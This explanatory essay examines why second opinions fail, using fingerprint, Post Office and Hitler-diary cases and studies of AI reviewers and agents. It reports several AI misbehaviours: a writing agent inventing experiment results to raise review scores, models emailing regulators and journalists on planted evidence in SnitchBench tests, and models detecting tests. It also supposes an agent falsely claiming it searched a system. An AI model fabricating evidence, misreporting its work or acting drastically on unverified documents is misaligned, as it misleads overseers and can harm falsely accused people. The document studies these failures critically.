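Framing can mislead fingerprint examiners even though they look at the marks themselves. A print from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete, and an examiner who expects certain features can see them when they are not there.

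In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI compared it with the millions of prints in its databases. The computer returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified Mayfield as the source, a second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

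The Spanish police laboratory reported on 13 April that its comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, an independent expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI later withdrew its identification and apologised.

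In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General named an unusual resemblance between the two men's fingerprints as a major cause of the mistaken identification. As many as ten small features, where ridges ended or split, were arranged in much the same way in both. After finding these, the examiners began to reason backward, using Mayfield's clear print to interpret the murky parts of the crime-scene print, and identified further similarities that weren't there. They also explained away differences. When the whole upper left part of the crime-scene print didn't match Mayfield's, they attributed that part to a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person.

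The size of the search added to the danger. The FBI's program looks for the prints that most resemble the one from the crime scene. If the real source's prints aren't in the database, as Daoud's weren't, the program returns the closest prints from other people.

An agent that searches a large ledger for signs of fraud can run into the same problem. Suppose that each of 200 honest suppliers has a 1% chance of showing a pattern that looks like fraud. An agent that checks them all will find at least one such pattern about 87% of the time. If the case file describes only the suspicious supplier, the reviewer can't tell that the agent also checked 199 others, and will probably treat the pattern as stronger evidence than it is.

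It is less clear that the story surrounding the evidence misled the examiners. They didn't know Mayfield's religion when they identified him, and the Office of the Inspector General found no sign that the pressure of a terrorism case was a significant cause. The second examiner knew the first one's conclusion, and some members of an international panel of experts thought this had "tainted" the verification. The Office found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without pressure to agree with an FBI colleague. It could not settle the question, because the second examiner declined an interview and had not been required to record the reasons for agreeing.

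Background information probably did make the error harder to correct. By the time of the Spanish report, the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Neither fact changed what the fingerprint looked like, but the investigators believed that such facts contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

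### Examiners shown their own matches again

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to mislead five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. In 2000, each examiner had declared a different pair of prints a match during an ordinary criminal investigation. About five years later, a colleague showed each of them their own pair again and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case.

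The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point within the next 12 months, but they didn't know that this was the test. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again declared a match. Three now said the prints definitely didn't match, and the fifth said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Dror and colleagues acknowledge that five is a small sample, but argue that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the new ones had changed their minds, about 10% would still have proved susceptible. This argument assumes that the story caused all four changes. The experiment had no control group of examiners who re-examined their old matches without a story, and experts sometimes change their minds about difficult material anyway, as the pathologists in Elmore's trial did. Two other experts confirmed all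 five matches without hearing the story, which makes ambiguous prints a less likely explanation for the changes. But with only five participants, the true proportion of examiners who would change their minds could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

The story also included a conclusion, that the prints were not supposed to match, so the experiment can't separate the effect of context from the effect of anchoring on that conclusion. In the group's earlier laboratory work, where the context was emotional and included no conclusion, students were more likely to declare a match, but only when the prints were unclear.

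Other researchers reported a different result in 2009. They had three groups of fingerprint specialists verify comparisons. The control group received no background, the second received a report that prompted certain conclusions, and the third was led to believe that the conclusions came from an internationally recognised expert working on his own case. The background made the specialists more cautious, and those who received it reached fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors than the control group. Laypeople who took a similar test were more strongly affected.

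Context can therefore change an expert's judgment without pushing it towards the answer the context suggests. A reviewer who senses that a case file is steering them may answer "inconclusive" instead. That could protect an innocent manager from a false accusation, but it would also make the second opinion less useful when the manager is guilty.

### The same quarrel told by each party

Researchers can test how much a language model's judgment depends on who is narrating by describing the same quarrel to it twice, once from each side. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,591 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They used disputes in which readers had sided with the writer. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other person's point of view, and 11 models then judged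 the narrator in each version.

On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the disputes. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for the smallest Llama model. The researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of these pairs. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing is "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Both descriptions could be accurate. A model that cleared the teenager also cleared the mother.

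The newer models differed widely in how often they cleared both narrators, and their rates also depended on how the researchers accessed them. Developers connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), while most of the public uses a website or app in which the company has added its own instructions.

| Model | Cleared both narrators, API | Cleared both narrators, consumer version |
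|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Klem and Peters could not determine what caused the differences between the two columns. A company that wants to know how easily a reviewer accepts a one-sided account should therefore test the reviewer in the setting where it will work. The amount of reasoning may also matter. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers.

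Clearing both narrators is not always a mistake. A rewritten story may add or remove a detail that matters, and a model can judge only the version it is given. Even a model that isn't sycophantic might clear both if each account leaves out what its narrator did wrong.

To reduce sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging its own user. If flattery were the main cause, the models should then have cleared both sides much less often. But GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rates of two Llama models hardly changed (68% to 64%, and 67% to 68%). The one-sided account itself therefore seems to have had a large effect. For second opinions, this is more worrying than flattery, because a consulting agent writes about the manager in the third person and is not asking the reviewer to excuse the agent's own behaviour.

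When the models could answer at length, they accepted both narrators' framings in 76% of the disputes. This figure is less reliable than the 48% figure, because GPT-4o decided which answers counted, whereas the 48% comes directly from the models' one-word verdicts. Klem and Peters checked GPT-4o's judgments of this kind on 100 answers. GPT-4o judged that 53% accepted the user's framing, while two human annotators put the figure at 31% and 36%.

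Generating opposing views helped a model, as thinking about the other side had helped Brenner's students. Cheng and colleagues gave models statements that rested on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". GPT-4o normally went along with the assumption in 84% of cases, but in 21% when prompted to generate two opposite perspectives. The researchers warn that users may not want two opposing answers on a sensitive subject. That is a smaller drawback for a reviewer, whose job is to consider whether the agent is wrong.

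### Why an honest agent still frames

An agent can produce a one-sided file without trying to persuade anyone if it searches with a suspicion in mind. In this case, the agent stopped searching once it found the message about deleting records, because the evidence seemed to fit together. The flood was recorded in the maintenance log, which the agent had no reason to open while it was looking for fraud. It could therefore tell the reviewer everything it had found and still leave out the flood, the most likely innocent explanation.

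Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and usually distinguish it from the way a lawyer deliberately selects evidence to argue a case. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether it also makes people overconfident. They suggested that people who have chosen an answer try to justify it by focusing on the evidence for it and disregarding the evidence against it. The FBI examiners' backward reasoning from Mayfield's print fits this description.

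AI agents may search in a similarly one-sided way. When Brown and colleagues told judges that a task was complete, some stopped checking before they reached the records showing that it wasn't. A consulting agent's suspicion comes from its own earlier steps, but it could affect the agent's search in much the same way.

Summarising can itself add a slant. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied "generalization bias" in language models' summaries of scientific research, a tendency to state findings more broadly than the original papers do. Changing "no contract found in the finance folder" to "no contract" broadens a finding in the same way. The change makes the summary shorter and easier to read, and an agent could make it without having any opinion about the manager.

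Telling the agent to be fair would therefore solve only part of the problem. The agent might choose more neutral words and include the sixty other suppliers if it had noticed them, but it can't report a flood it never found out about. It could still report which folders it opened, what it searched for and which systems it couldn't access. A reviewer who knew the agent had looked only in the finance folder and the mailbox would have a reason to ask about the rest.

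### What a good summary can do

Summaries are still necessary. A ledger of several thousand lines and a full mailbox may not fit in a model's context window, and no compliance officer has time to read them for every alert. A focused summary can also reveal a pattern that is easy to miss in the originals, for example that all nine payments in the ledger were just under the limit for a second signature.

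Even a reviewer who receives the whole record has to decide where to look, and one who has heard about the nine payments will probably start with them. They may then follow much the same path as the agent and stop at the same email.

A short account can also be nearly as informative as a long one. In Brenner and colleagues' first experiment, students who read only the neutral background paragraph predicted the proportion of jurors who favoured the plaintiff with an average error of 21 percentage points, compared with 18 for students who also read both sides' arguments. But the researchers knew the whole case when they wrote that paragraph, and took care to include every fact that either side would use. An agent in the middle of an investigation doesn't know which facts those are.

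Access to the original evidence doesn't always prevent errors either. The FBI examiners had worked from a digital photograph, and the FBI at first blamed the mistake partly on the image quality and on not having the bag itself. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the image quality had not caused the error and that access to the bag would not necessarily have prevented it. The main problem was how the examiners interpreted what they could see. The investigators recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's, so that the suspect's print can't influence what they find.

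The fraud summary could be a reasonable way to bring the nine payments to a busy reviewer's attention. It would be much safer if the agent added one sentence explaining that sixty other suppliers also have no contract in the folder and that it could not open the legal department's system.

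## Why false evidence misleads every reviewer who relies on it

Suppose the agent adds that sentence, finds the flood in the maintenance log, and sends the reviewer a balanced case file with no verdict. The file quotes in full the message about deleting the supplier's records, but the manager never wrote it. A colleague who wanted the manager dismissed sent it from the manager's unlocked computer.

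A reviewer can check whether the documents in this file support a suspicion of fraud. They may notice that the agent overlooked an innocent explanation or gave too much weight to the missing contract. But good reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false conclusion, and nothing in the file shows who actually wrote the message. The agent accepted it as genuine because almost all company mail is, and the reviewer will probably accept it for the same reason.

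People may have reasons to plant evidence where an agent will find it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that bad actors could use fabricated evidence to mislead the people who review AI reports, or use the reporting channels to damage colleagues' careers. A guilty manager could also put a forged contract in the finance folder to look innocent.

A careless forger may leave a contradiction in the file. If the message is dated a month before the company bought the accounting software it mentions, and the file includes the purchase date, an attentive reviewer can spot the problem without any other source.

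The message in this example contains no such slip. It came from the manager's own account on a plausible date, so a reviewer won't find the problem by rereading it. The evidence against it may be in the door records, which show that the manager had already left the building.

Evidence can also be false even if nobody forged it. For example, the company might have lost some suppliers' contract numbers when it changed its accounting software. A check of the ledger's provenance would then correctly find that the ledger was genuine and that nobody had tampered with it. To discover the error, someone would have to compare the ledger with a record that the software did not produce, such as a supplier's copy of the contract.

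### How many reviewers it takes to notice

Suppose each reviewer has probability d of noticing that a piece of evidence is false. If n reviewers each notice this independently of the others, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so at least one notices it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Reviewers | d = 0 | d = 5% | d = 20% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 36% | 75% |
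| 3 | 0% | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |

Extra reviewers help a good deal when each has a fair chance, d, of noticing the fake. If the file contains no sign of it, d is 0 and no number of reviewers will catch it.

Using an average value of d can overstate how many forgeries a large panel will catch. Suppose half of all forgeries are clumsy and each reviewer notices 40% of those, while the other half are undetectable from the file. Each reviewer then notices 20% of forgeries overall. Three reviewers together catch 39%, rather than the 49% calculated from that average, and even a thousand reviewers can't catch more than half.

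The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly doubts 10% of genuine documents, 27% of those documents will be doubted by at least one of three reviewers. The company then needs a way to tell which doubts are justified, and adding reviewers of the same file only produces more doubts.

### Planted evidence in the invoice case

In the earlier version of the invoice case, damning evidence appeared in 90 of the 100 guilty cases and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. The probability of fraud therefore could not exceed 50%, however many reviewers agreed. Dietrich and List derived a similar limit for juries.

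If people plant damning evidence in another 180 innocent cases, it appears in 270 of the 900 innocent cases, or 30% instead of 10%. It still appears in 90 guilty cases, so only 90 of the 360 files that contain it concern real fraud, and the ceiling falls to 25%.

| Reviewers who all find fraud | Probability of fraud, no planted evidence | Probability of fraud, with planted evidence |
|---|---|---|
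| 1 | 34% | 21% |
| 2 | 47% | 24% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 24.9% |
| No limit on number | 50% | 25% |

Reviewers in both the middle and right-hand columns are right about what a file suggests 90% of the time. But the second opinion raises the probability of fraud by 14 percentage points in the middle column and by about 3 in the right-hand column.

Planted evidence also makes genuine evidence less convincing. In 90 of these cases a guilty manager left damning evidence, but a reviewer can't tell them from the cases in which someone planted it. A guilty manager can exploit this by claiming that a genuine message is forged.

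If each reviewer had a 20% chance of noticing planted evidence, at least one of three would notice it in about 88 of the 180 cases. Dropping those cases would raise the ceiling to 33%, if the reviewers never mistook genuine evidence for planted. Separate evidence that the forger could not reach would help more. If the second reviewer judged such evidence, and it was damning in only 10% of innocent cases, the probability of fraud would be 55% when both reviewers concluded that fraud had occurred.

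The relevant rate of planting on this scale is the rate among cases that reach a reviewer. Such planting must be rare in ordinary companies, but it may be more common among reviewed cases because a person may plant evidence precisely to get a case reviewed.

### Papers about experiments that never took place

A scientist reviewing a conference paper is in much the same position as someone reviewing a case file. The scientist reads an account of experiments and judges whether the conclusions follow, usually without having watched the experiments.

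In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write papers about AI that presented invented results persuasively. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers using only the text. The researchers calibrated the passing mark on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of its submissions. With a mark chosen to match that rate, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. With a slightly lower mark, they accepted up to 82%.

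Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended acceptance. Depending on the presentation style, o3 flagged 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers for integrity concerns and scored 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged high enough for acceptance. The other two models also often accepted papers they had flagged, but they flagged fewer than one paper in ten, so their acceptance percentages are based on only a few papers.

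Jiang and colleagues then asked the models directly whether each of 50 fabricated papers and 50 real submissions contained fabricated or unsupported material. They asked this either as part of a normal review or on its own.

| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, review with fabrication check | 82% | 45% |
| o3, fabrication check only | 98% | 84% |
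| o4-mini, review with fabrication check | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, fabrication check only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, review with fabrication check | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, fabrication check only | 24% | 12% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the check was part of a review, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 caught none of the fabricated papers, so a panel of all three models would have caught no more of them than o3 alone.

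With the check alone, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers, an excellent value for d in the formula, but it also flagged 84% of the real ones. If half the papers in a pile are fabricated, a flag from o3 raises the probability that a paper is fabricated only from 50% to 54%.

Including the check in the review did not make the reviewers stricter, either. The share of papers in which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer to approve any flagged paper before it is accepted, so that a recorded doubt affects the decision.

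These reviewers are older models, and newer ones may be better at detecting implausible numbers. But if the results are plausible and consistent, a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether anyone ran the experiment. The forger in this study also had no information about the reviewers and could not revise a paper after seeing their comments. Someone who can test a forgery on the model a company uses as its reviewer has an easier task.

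*BadScientist* used deliberate fabrication, but an AI agent may also invent evidence without being told to deceive. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that runs real experiments and writes papers about them. An AI reviewer sometimes said that a paper had too few ablation studies, which test a method with one component removed. The writing agent often invented some in response, and the review score went up.

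The developers told the agent not to invent data or results, but it still tended to do so unless they gave it a detailed, structured summary of the real experiments. Even then, some finished papers described experiments that were never run. The developers concluded that a reviewer would need access to the code and result files to notice this.

A reviewer could also receive false evidence by asking a consulting agent for more information. If the reviewer asks whether the agent searched the legal department's system, the agent might falsely claim that it did and found no contract. That answer would make the case file more convincing but less accurate.

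### Citations that nobody looked up

A fabricated citation in a scientific paper is easy to expose, but only if somebody looks outside the file and searches for the publication it names. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and having people check the suspicious references. Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 53 papers that contained them.

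Ansari classified 66 of the citations as complete inventions. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors credited with a paper they had not written. In four, the main fault was a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper. Two still contained placeholder text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname". A reviewer could have noticed the placeholders without looking anything up.

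Searching for the exact title would have exposed most of these citations within about a minute. d may be close to 1 for a reviewer who searches, but it is close to 0 for one who only checks whether a title sounds plausible, so five reviewers who don't search are hardly better than one. Ansari concludes that checking citations is not part of reviewers' normal work at such conferences.

These figures can't be used to estimate d, because the scan covered only accepted papers. Any papers that reviewers rejected after noticing fabricated citations are missing from the data. The sample also includes only citations that failed a lookup, so it contains no real papers cited for claims they don't make. Finding those requires comparing each cited paper with what the author says about it. Skepthical, an AI reviewer described in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), retrieves the cited papers and makes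 this comparison.

Hallucinated references, which are references made up by a language model, also appear outside NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 papers containing them at conferences on language processing. Such papers were rare in earlier years, with only two at one of the 2024 conferences.

But a failed lookup does not prove fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research and found 30 hallucinated ones in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the suspicious-looking references were valid variants or ordinary mistakes. Similarly, a supplier missing from a company register may be a sham, or someone may have misspelt the name.

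A successful lookup can mislead too. Ansari found that one of the fabricated citations had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper, which was later corrected. A language model may have learned the false citation from that list and repeated it. A reviewer who searched for the title and found the same list could have taken it as confirmation.

### Invented details in medical cases

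In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 simulated medical cases, each with one invented detail, to test whether the models would question it. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives the examples of a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The models elaborated on the false details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced these errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

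A model with good medical knowledge could have questioned these details, because no such test or symptom exists. A false result from a real test would be harder to catch. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the potassium level in a patient's file may look normal even though it belongs to someone else. Someone would have to take another sample to find the mistake, because a warning to be careful would not reveal it.

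Wording may also affect whether a model accepts a false detail. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Klang, a senior researcher on the study, said that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. A model may therefore repeat a fabricated recommendation from a hospital discharge note as though it were standard care. It may likewise accept a forged company email written in ordinary business language.

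### The Post Office's missing money

Unintentional errors in a computer system can mislead people for years. The British Post Office recorded its branches' transactions in Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch had less money than it should have, the Post Office often blamed the person running the branch. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and other workers in England and Wales between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, relying on Horizon data to prove that the losses were real.

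Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough for statutory public inquiry* reports that computer errors had caused the apparent losses shown by the Post Office's Horizon system, and that the Post Office had not investigated them. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction.

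Investigators, prosecutors and courts in these cases all started from the same accounts. If the accounts had been accurate, suspecting the person in charge of the branch would often have been reasonable. A prosecutor's agreement with an investigator therefore did little to confirm that any money was missing. Some of the accused pleaded guilty, so the high conviction rate does not mean that a court weighed the figures in every case.

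A court trying one postmaster saw the accounts of one branch, so it could also have missed unexplained losses at many other branches using the same software, which might suggest a fault in the software. The reviewer in the invoice case has the same difficulty when the file omits the sixty other suppliers without contracts.

The software was only partly to blame. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports the inquiry's finding that several senior people knew the version in use until 2010 could make errors. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office did not reveal the problems until a court case forced it to. The people deciding the cases therefore lacked existing evidence that could have exposed the mistakes.

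The law made the accounts harder to challenge. BCS (2025), Britain's professional body for computing, was among the organisations that called for a review of the legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate. Under such a presumption, courts don't need proof that every routine record is reliable. But when a record is wrong, the presumption makes people less likely to look for the error, and the person accused may lack the technical information needed to find it.

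### The Hitler diaries

Experts who compare a doubtful document with known examples also depend on those examples being genuine. In April 1983, the West German magazine Stern announced that it had acquired Adolf Hitler's diaries. Konrad Kujau, a forger in Stuttgart, had written them.

Before publication, Stern had three handwriting experts compare writing from the find with samples of Hitler's handwriting, and all three judged it authentic. But some of the samples came from the collection of Gerd Heidemann, the reporter who had obtained the diaries, and Kujau had forged those too. An expert could therefore correctly conclude that the same person had written the diaries and these samples, but mistake Kujau's handwriting for Hitler's.

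The experts could make the same mistake without influencing one another. Better training in comparing handwriting would not have solved the problem, since Kujau had written both sets of documents and a more skilled examiner might have matched them with even more confidence. A reviewer who compares the manager's suspicious message with earlier messages from the same account takes a similar risk if the colleague wrote some of those too.

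Kujau had also copied much of the content from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. Parts of the diaries therefore matched the historical record, but this was not evidence that Hitler had written them.

Tests of the materials settled the question. Less than two weeks after the announcement, West Germany's Federal Archives declared the diaries fake, partly because the paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war. This evidence depended on when the paper was made, so Kujau's ability to imitate Hitler's handwriting did not affect it.

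### AI agents and staged misconduct

Researchers who test whether AI agents will report wrongdoing usually have to invent the wrongdoing, so their tests also show how agents respond to fabricated evidence. In SnitchBench, created by the software developer Theo Browne, an agent reads internal documents from a fictional drug company that is hiding deaths in a clinical trial.

*How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports Browne's results for a version in which the agent could send email and was told to act boldly in line with its values. The models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, did so every time, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

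Willison then gave several models four of the documents together. Claude Opus 4 emailed US regulators to report at least 12 deaths, and o4-mini emailed the fictional company's own compliance and legal staff to report 7. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote to journalists. The reports gave different death tolls and went to different recipients, but all the models treated the documents as evidence of a real fraud. Someone who received the three reports separately might have thought they corroborated one another.

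The agent in Willison's version could only write logs and send email, so it could report the fraud or ask somebody about it, but not look up the company or inspect the records behind the documents. The instructions also pushed it to act, and Willison describes the exercise as "play-acting". The results show that models will act on planted documents, but not how strongly the models believe them.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) used a wider range of staged misconduct and found that reporting rates varied greatly between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An agent's decision to report therefore depends partly on its instructions, task and tools, which have no bearing on whether the evidence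 is genuine, so a company should not treat the decision as a judgment that the documents are authentic.

Reporting can also take less obvious forms. In an example from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a model asked to improve a fundraising email to investors finds a planted legal file indicating that the company's main client uses its product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes adds this concern to the email. If this happened in a real company and the file were a forgery, the email would give investors a false accusation.

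Anthropic warns in the Claude 4 system card, which Willison quotes, that whistleblowing may misfire if users give agents "incomplete or misleading information" and tell them to take bold action. A later card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, still advises against giving a model powerful tools when it may see what a reasonable person could take as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

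### Whether it helps to suspect a test

A model could try to avoid acting on false evidence by first asking whether the whole situation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

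The models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but they also flag many real cases as possible tests. In one part of the study, six models classified only records of real use and averaged about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means every answer was "test". Three leading models averaged above 0.83 on a selection of actual tests.

Suppose one in ten cases reaching a reviewer is staged, and the reviewer suspects 83% of staged cases and 50% of real ones. Among 1,000 cases, it would suspect 83 staged cases and 450 real ones, so only about 16% of its suspicions would be correct. If it dismissed every case it suspected, it would ignore half of the real ones. It could require stronger signs of a test before dismissing a case, but it would then miss more of the staged ones. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different parts of the study and the models answered different questions.

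Telling a model that the case is real doesn't remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were dealing with real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%.

Serious accusations may be especially likely to look staged. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test because of the task itself. If a reviewer has seen many invented frauds and few real ones, even a real email ordering staff to destroy records may look like part of a test.

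Ordinary faults can also arouse suspicion. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models in real use show signs of suspecting a test at rates similar to those in its realistic simulations. One participant in an online discussion of the paper said this can happen when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it. An agent that can't open the legal department's system might become suspicious for the same reason, although locked systems are common in real companies.

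Suspecting that a case is a test helps even less against a forger inside a real company. In a staged case, the company, its staff and its records may all be invented, so a model might notice something artificial in any of them. In the invoice case, the colleague planted one forged message in a mailbox full of real ones. A reviewer could correctly conclude that the company is real and still accept the forgery.

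A specific doubt is easier to act on. If the reviewer asks whether the manager was at the computer when the message went out, someone can compare the time it was sent with the building's door records.

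## Ways to give a reviewer an independent view

Comparing a message with the door records takes time and access that a reviewer may not have, while hiding the first verdict takes almost no effort. But the easiest remedies change little of what the reviewer knows, so they remove only one source of dependence.

### Withholding the first verdict

The smallest change is to withhold the agent's conclusion until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, then disclose the conclusion and log any change of mind. Forensic scientists, who have worked out this procedure in the most detail, call it sequential unmasking because the examiner receives information in stages.

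In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone, writes down its features and states how confident they are in each. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after this step. If the comparison leads them to revise their earlier notes, they record the change.

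The original procedure allowed any number of documented changes. Dror and colleagues wanted limits, because documenting changes makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also ask a second examiner for a blind review whenever the first one reverses a confident judgment.

In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version of linear sequential unmasking for any kind of forensic work, including work that involves no comparison. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, explain the method's three criteria for deciding what an examiner should see first. Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning varies from one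 examiner to another, and relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners use the paper's worksheet to score each item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with higher scores being worse.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
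| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

These scores are the researchers' own judgments, based on published experiments. A confession scores 5 for irrelevance because it can't change what a fingerprint looks like, although it matters a great deal to a court.

Many laboratories would need a case manager, who reads everything first and decides what the examiner sees and when. For an AI reviewer, a simple program could do part of this job. The consulting agent would enter its verdict in a separate field, and the program would withhold that verdict until the reviewer had answered.

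This procedure still lets the reviewer benefit from the first opinion. Suppose the agent noticed that all nine payments were just under the limit for a second signature, and the reviewer overlooked it. Once the reviewer sees the agent's reasoning, it can check the amounts in the ledger and revise its answer. The log should record whether the reviewer changed its mind because of something it found or because the agent seemed sure. The company can then use the reviewer's first answer to judge whether the two reached the same conclusion independently, and the revised answer to decide what to do.

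Withholding the verdict protects the reviewer's first answer from anchoring. Cooper and colleagues' screening records and Elmore's trial of pathologists both suggest that this effect is real. Withholding the verdict does not correct a slanted file or false evidence. If the reviewer would otherwise defer as readily as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Brown and colleagues' experiment, withholding the verdict would raise the probability of fraud, when both reviewers agree, from 41% to 47%.

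### The dispute over sequencing

Some laboratories already work this way. According to a passage quoted in *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory paid more attention to linear examination partly because of the official findings on circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives simpler examples: a handwriting expert should study the doubtful document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, and a pathologist should examine the body before anything else. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote the worksheet because they found that laboratories had received little practical guidance. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, suggests that good records of the process could also help jurors evaluate an expert's testimony.

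The order of information may matter less than this approach assumes. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of the task, to assess whether a fictitious man convicted of rape would reoffend. They filled in a standard risk scale, learned the correct score, which was below average, and said how closely their final assessment would follow it. Irrelevant information about the case made them depart further from the score. Showing it after they had filled in the scale, instead of before, did not reduce this bias, and the data favoured no effect of order over some effect by a factor of about six.

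Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that their own method would leave out irrelevant information. They added that real experts don't learn the correct score, and that the design could not show how anyone's assessment changed along the way. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) said that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often use information that isn't. They agreed that researchers should test experts and the other parts of the method.

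A reviewer of suspected fraud is in much the same position as those psychologists. It is fairly clear what matters when comparing two fingerprints, but in a fraud case it is hard to say in advance whether a manager's debts or a flooded warehouse will matter. The first reviewer's verdict is easier to deal with, because a company can identify it and withhold it from the second reviewer.

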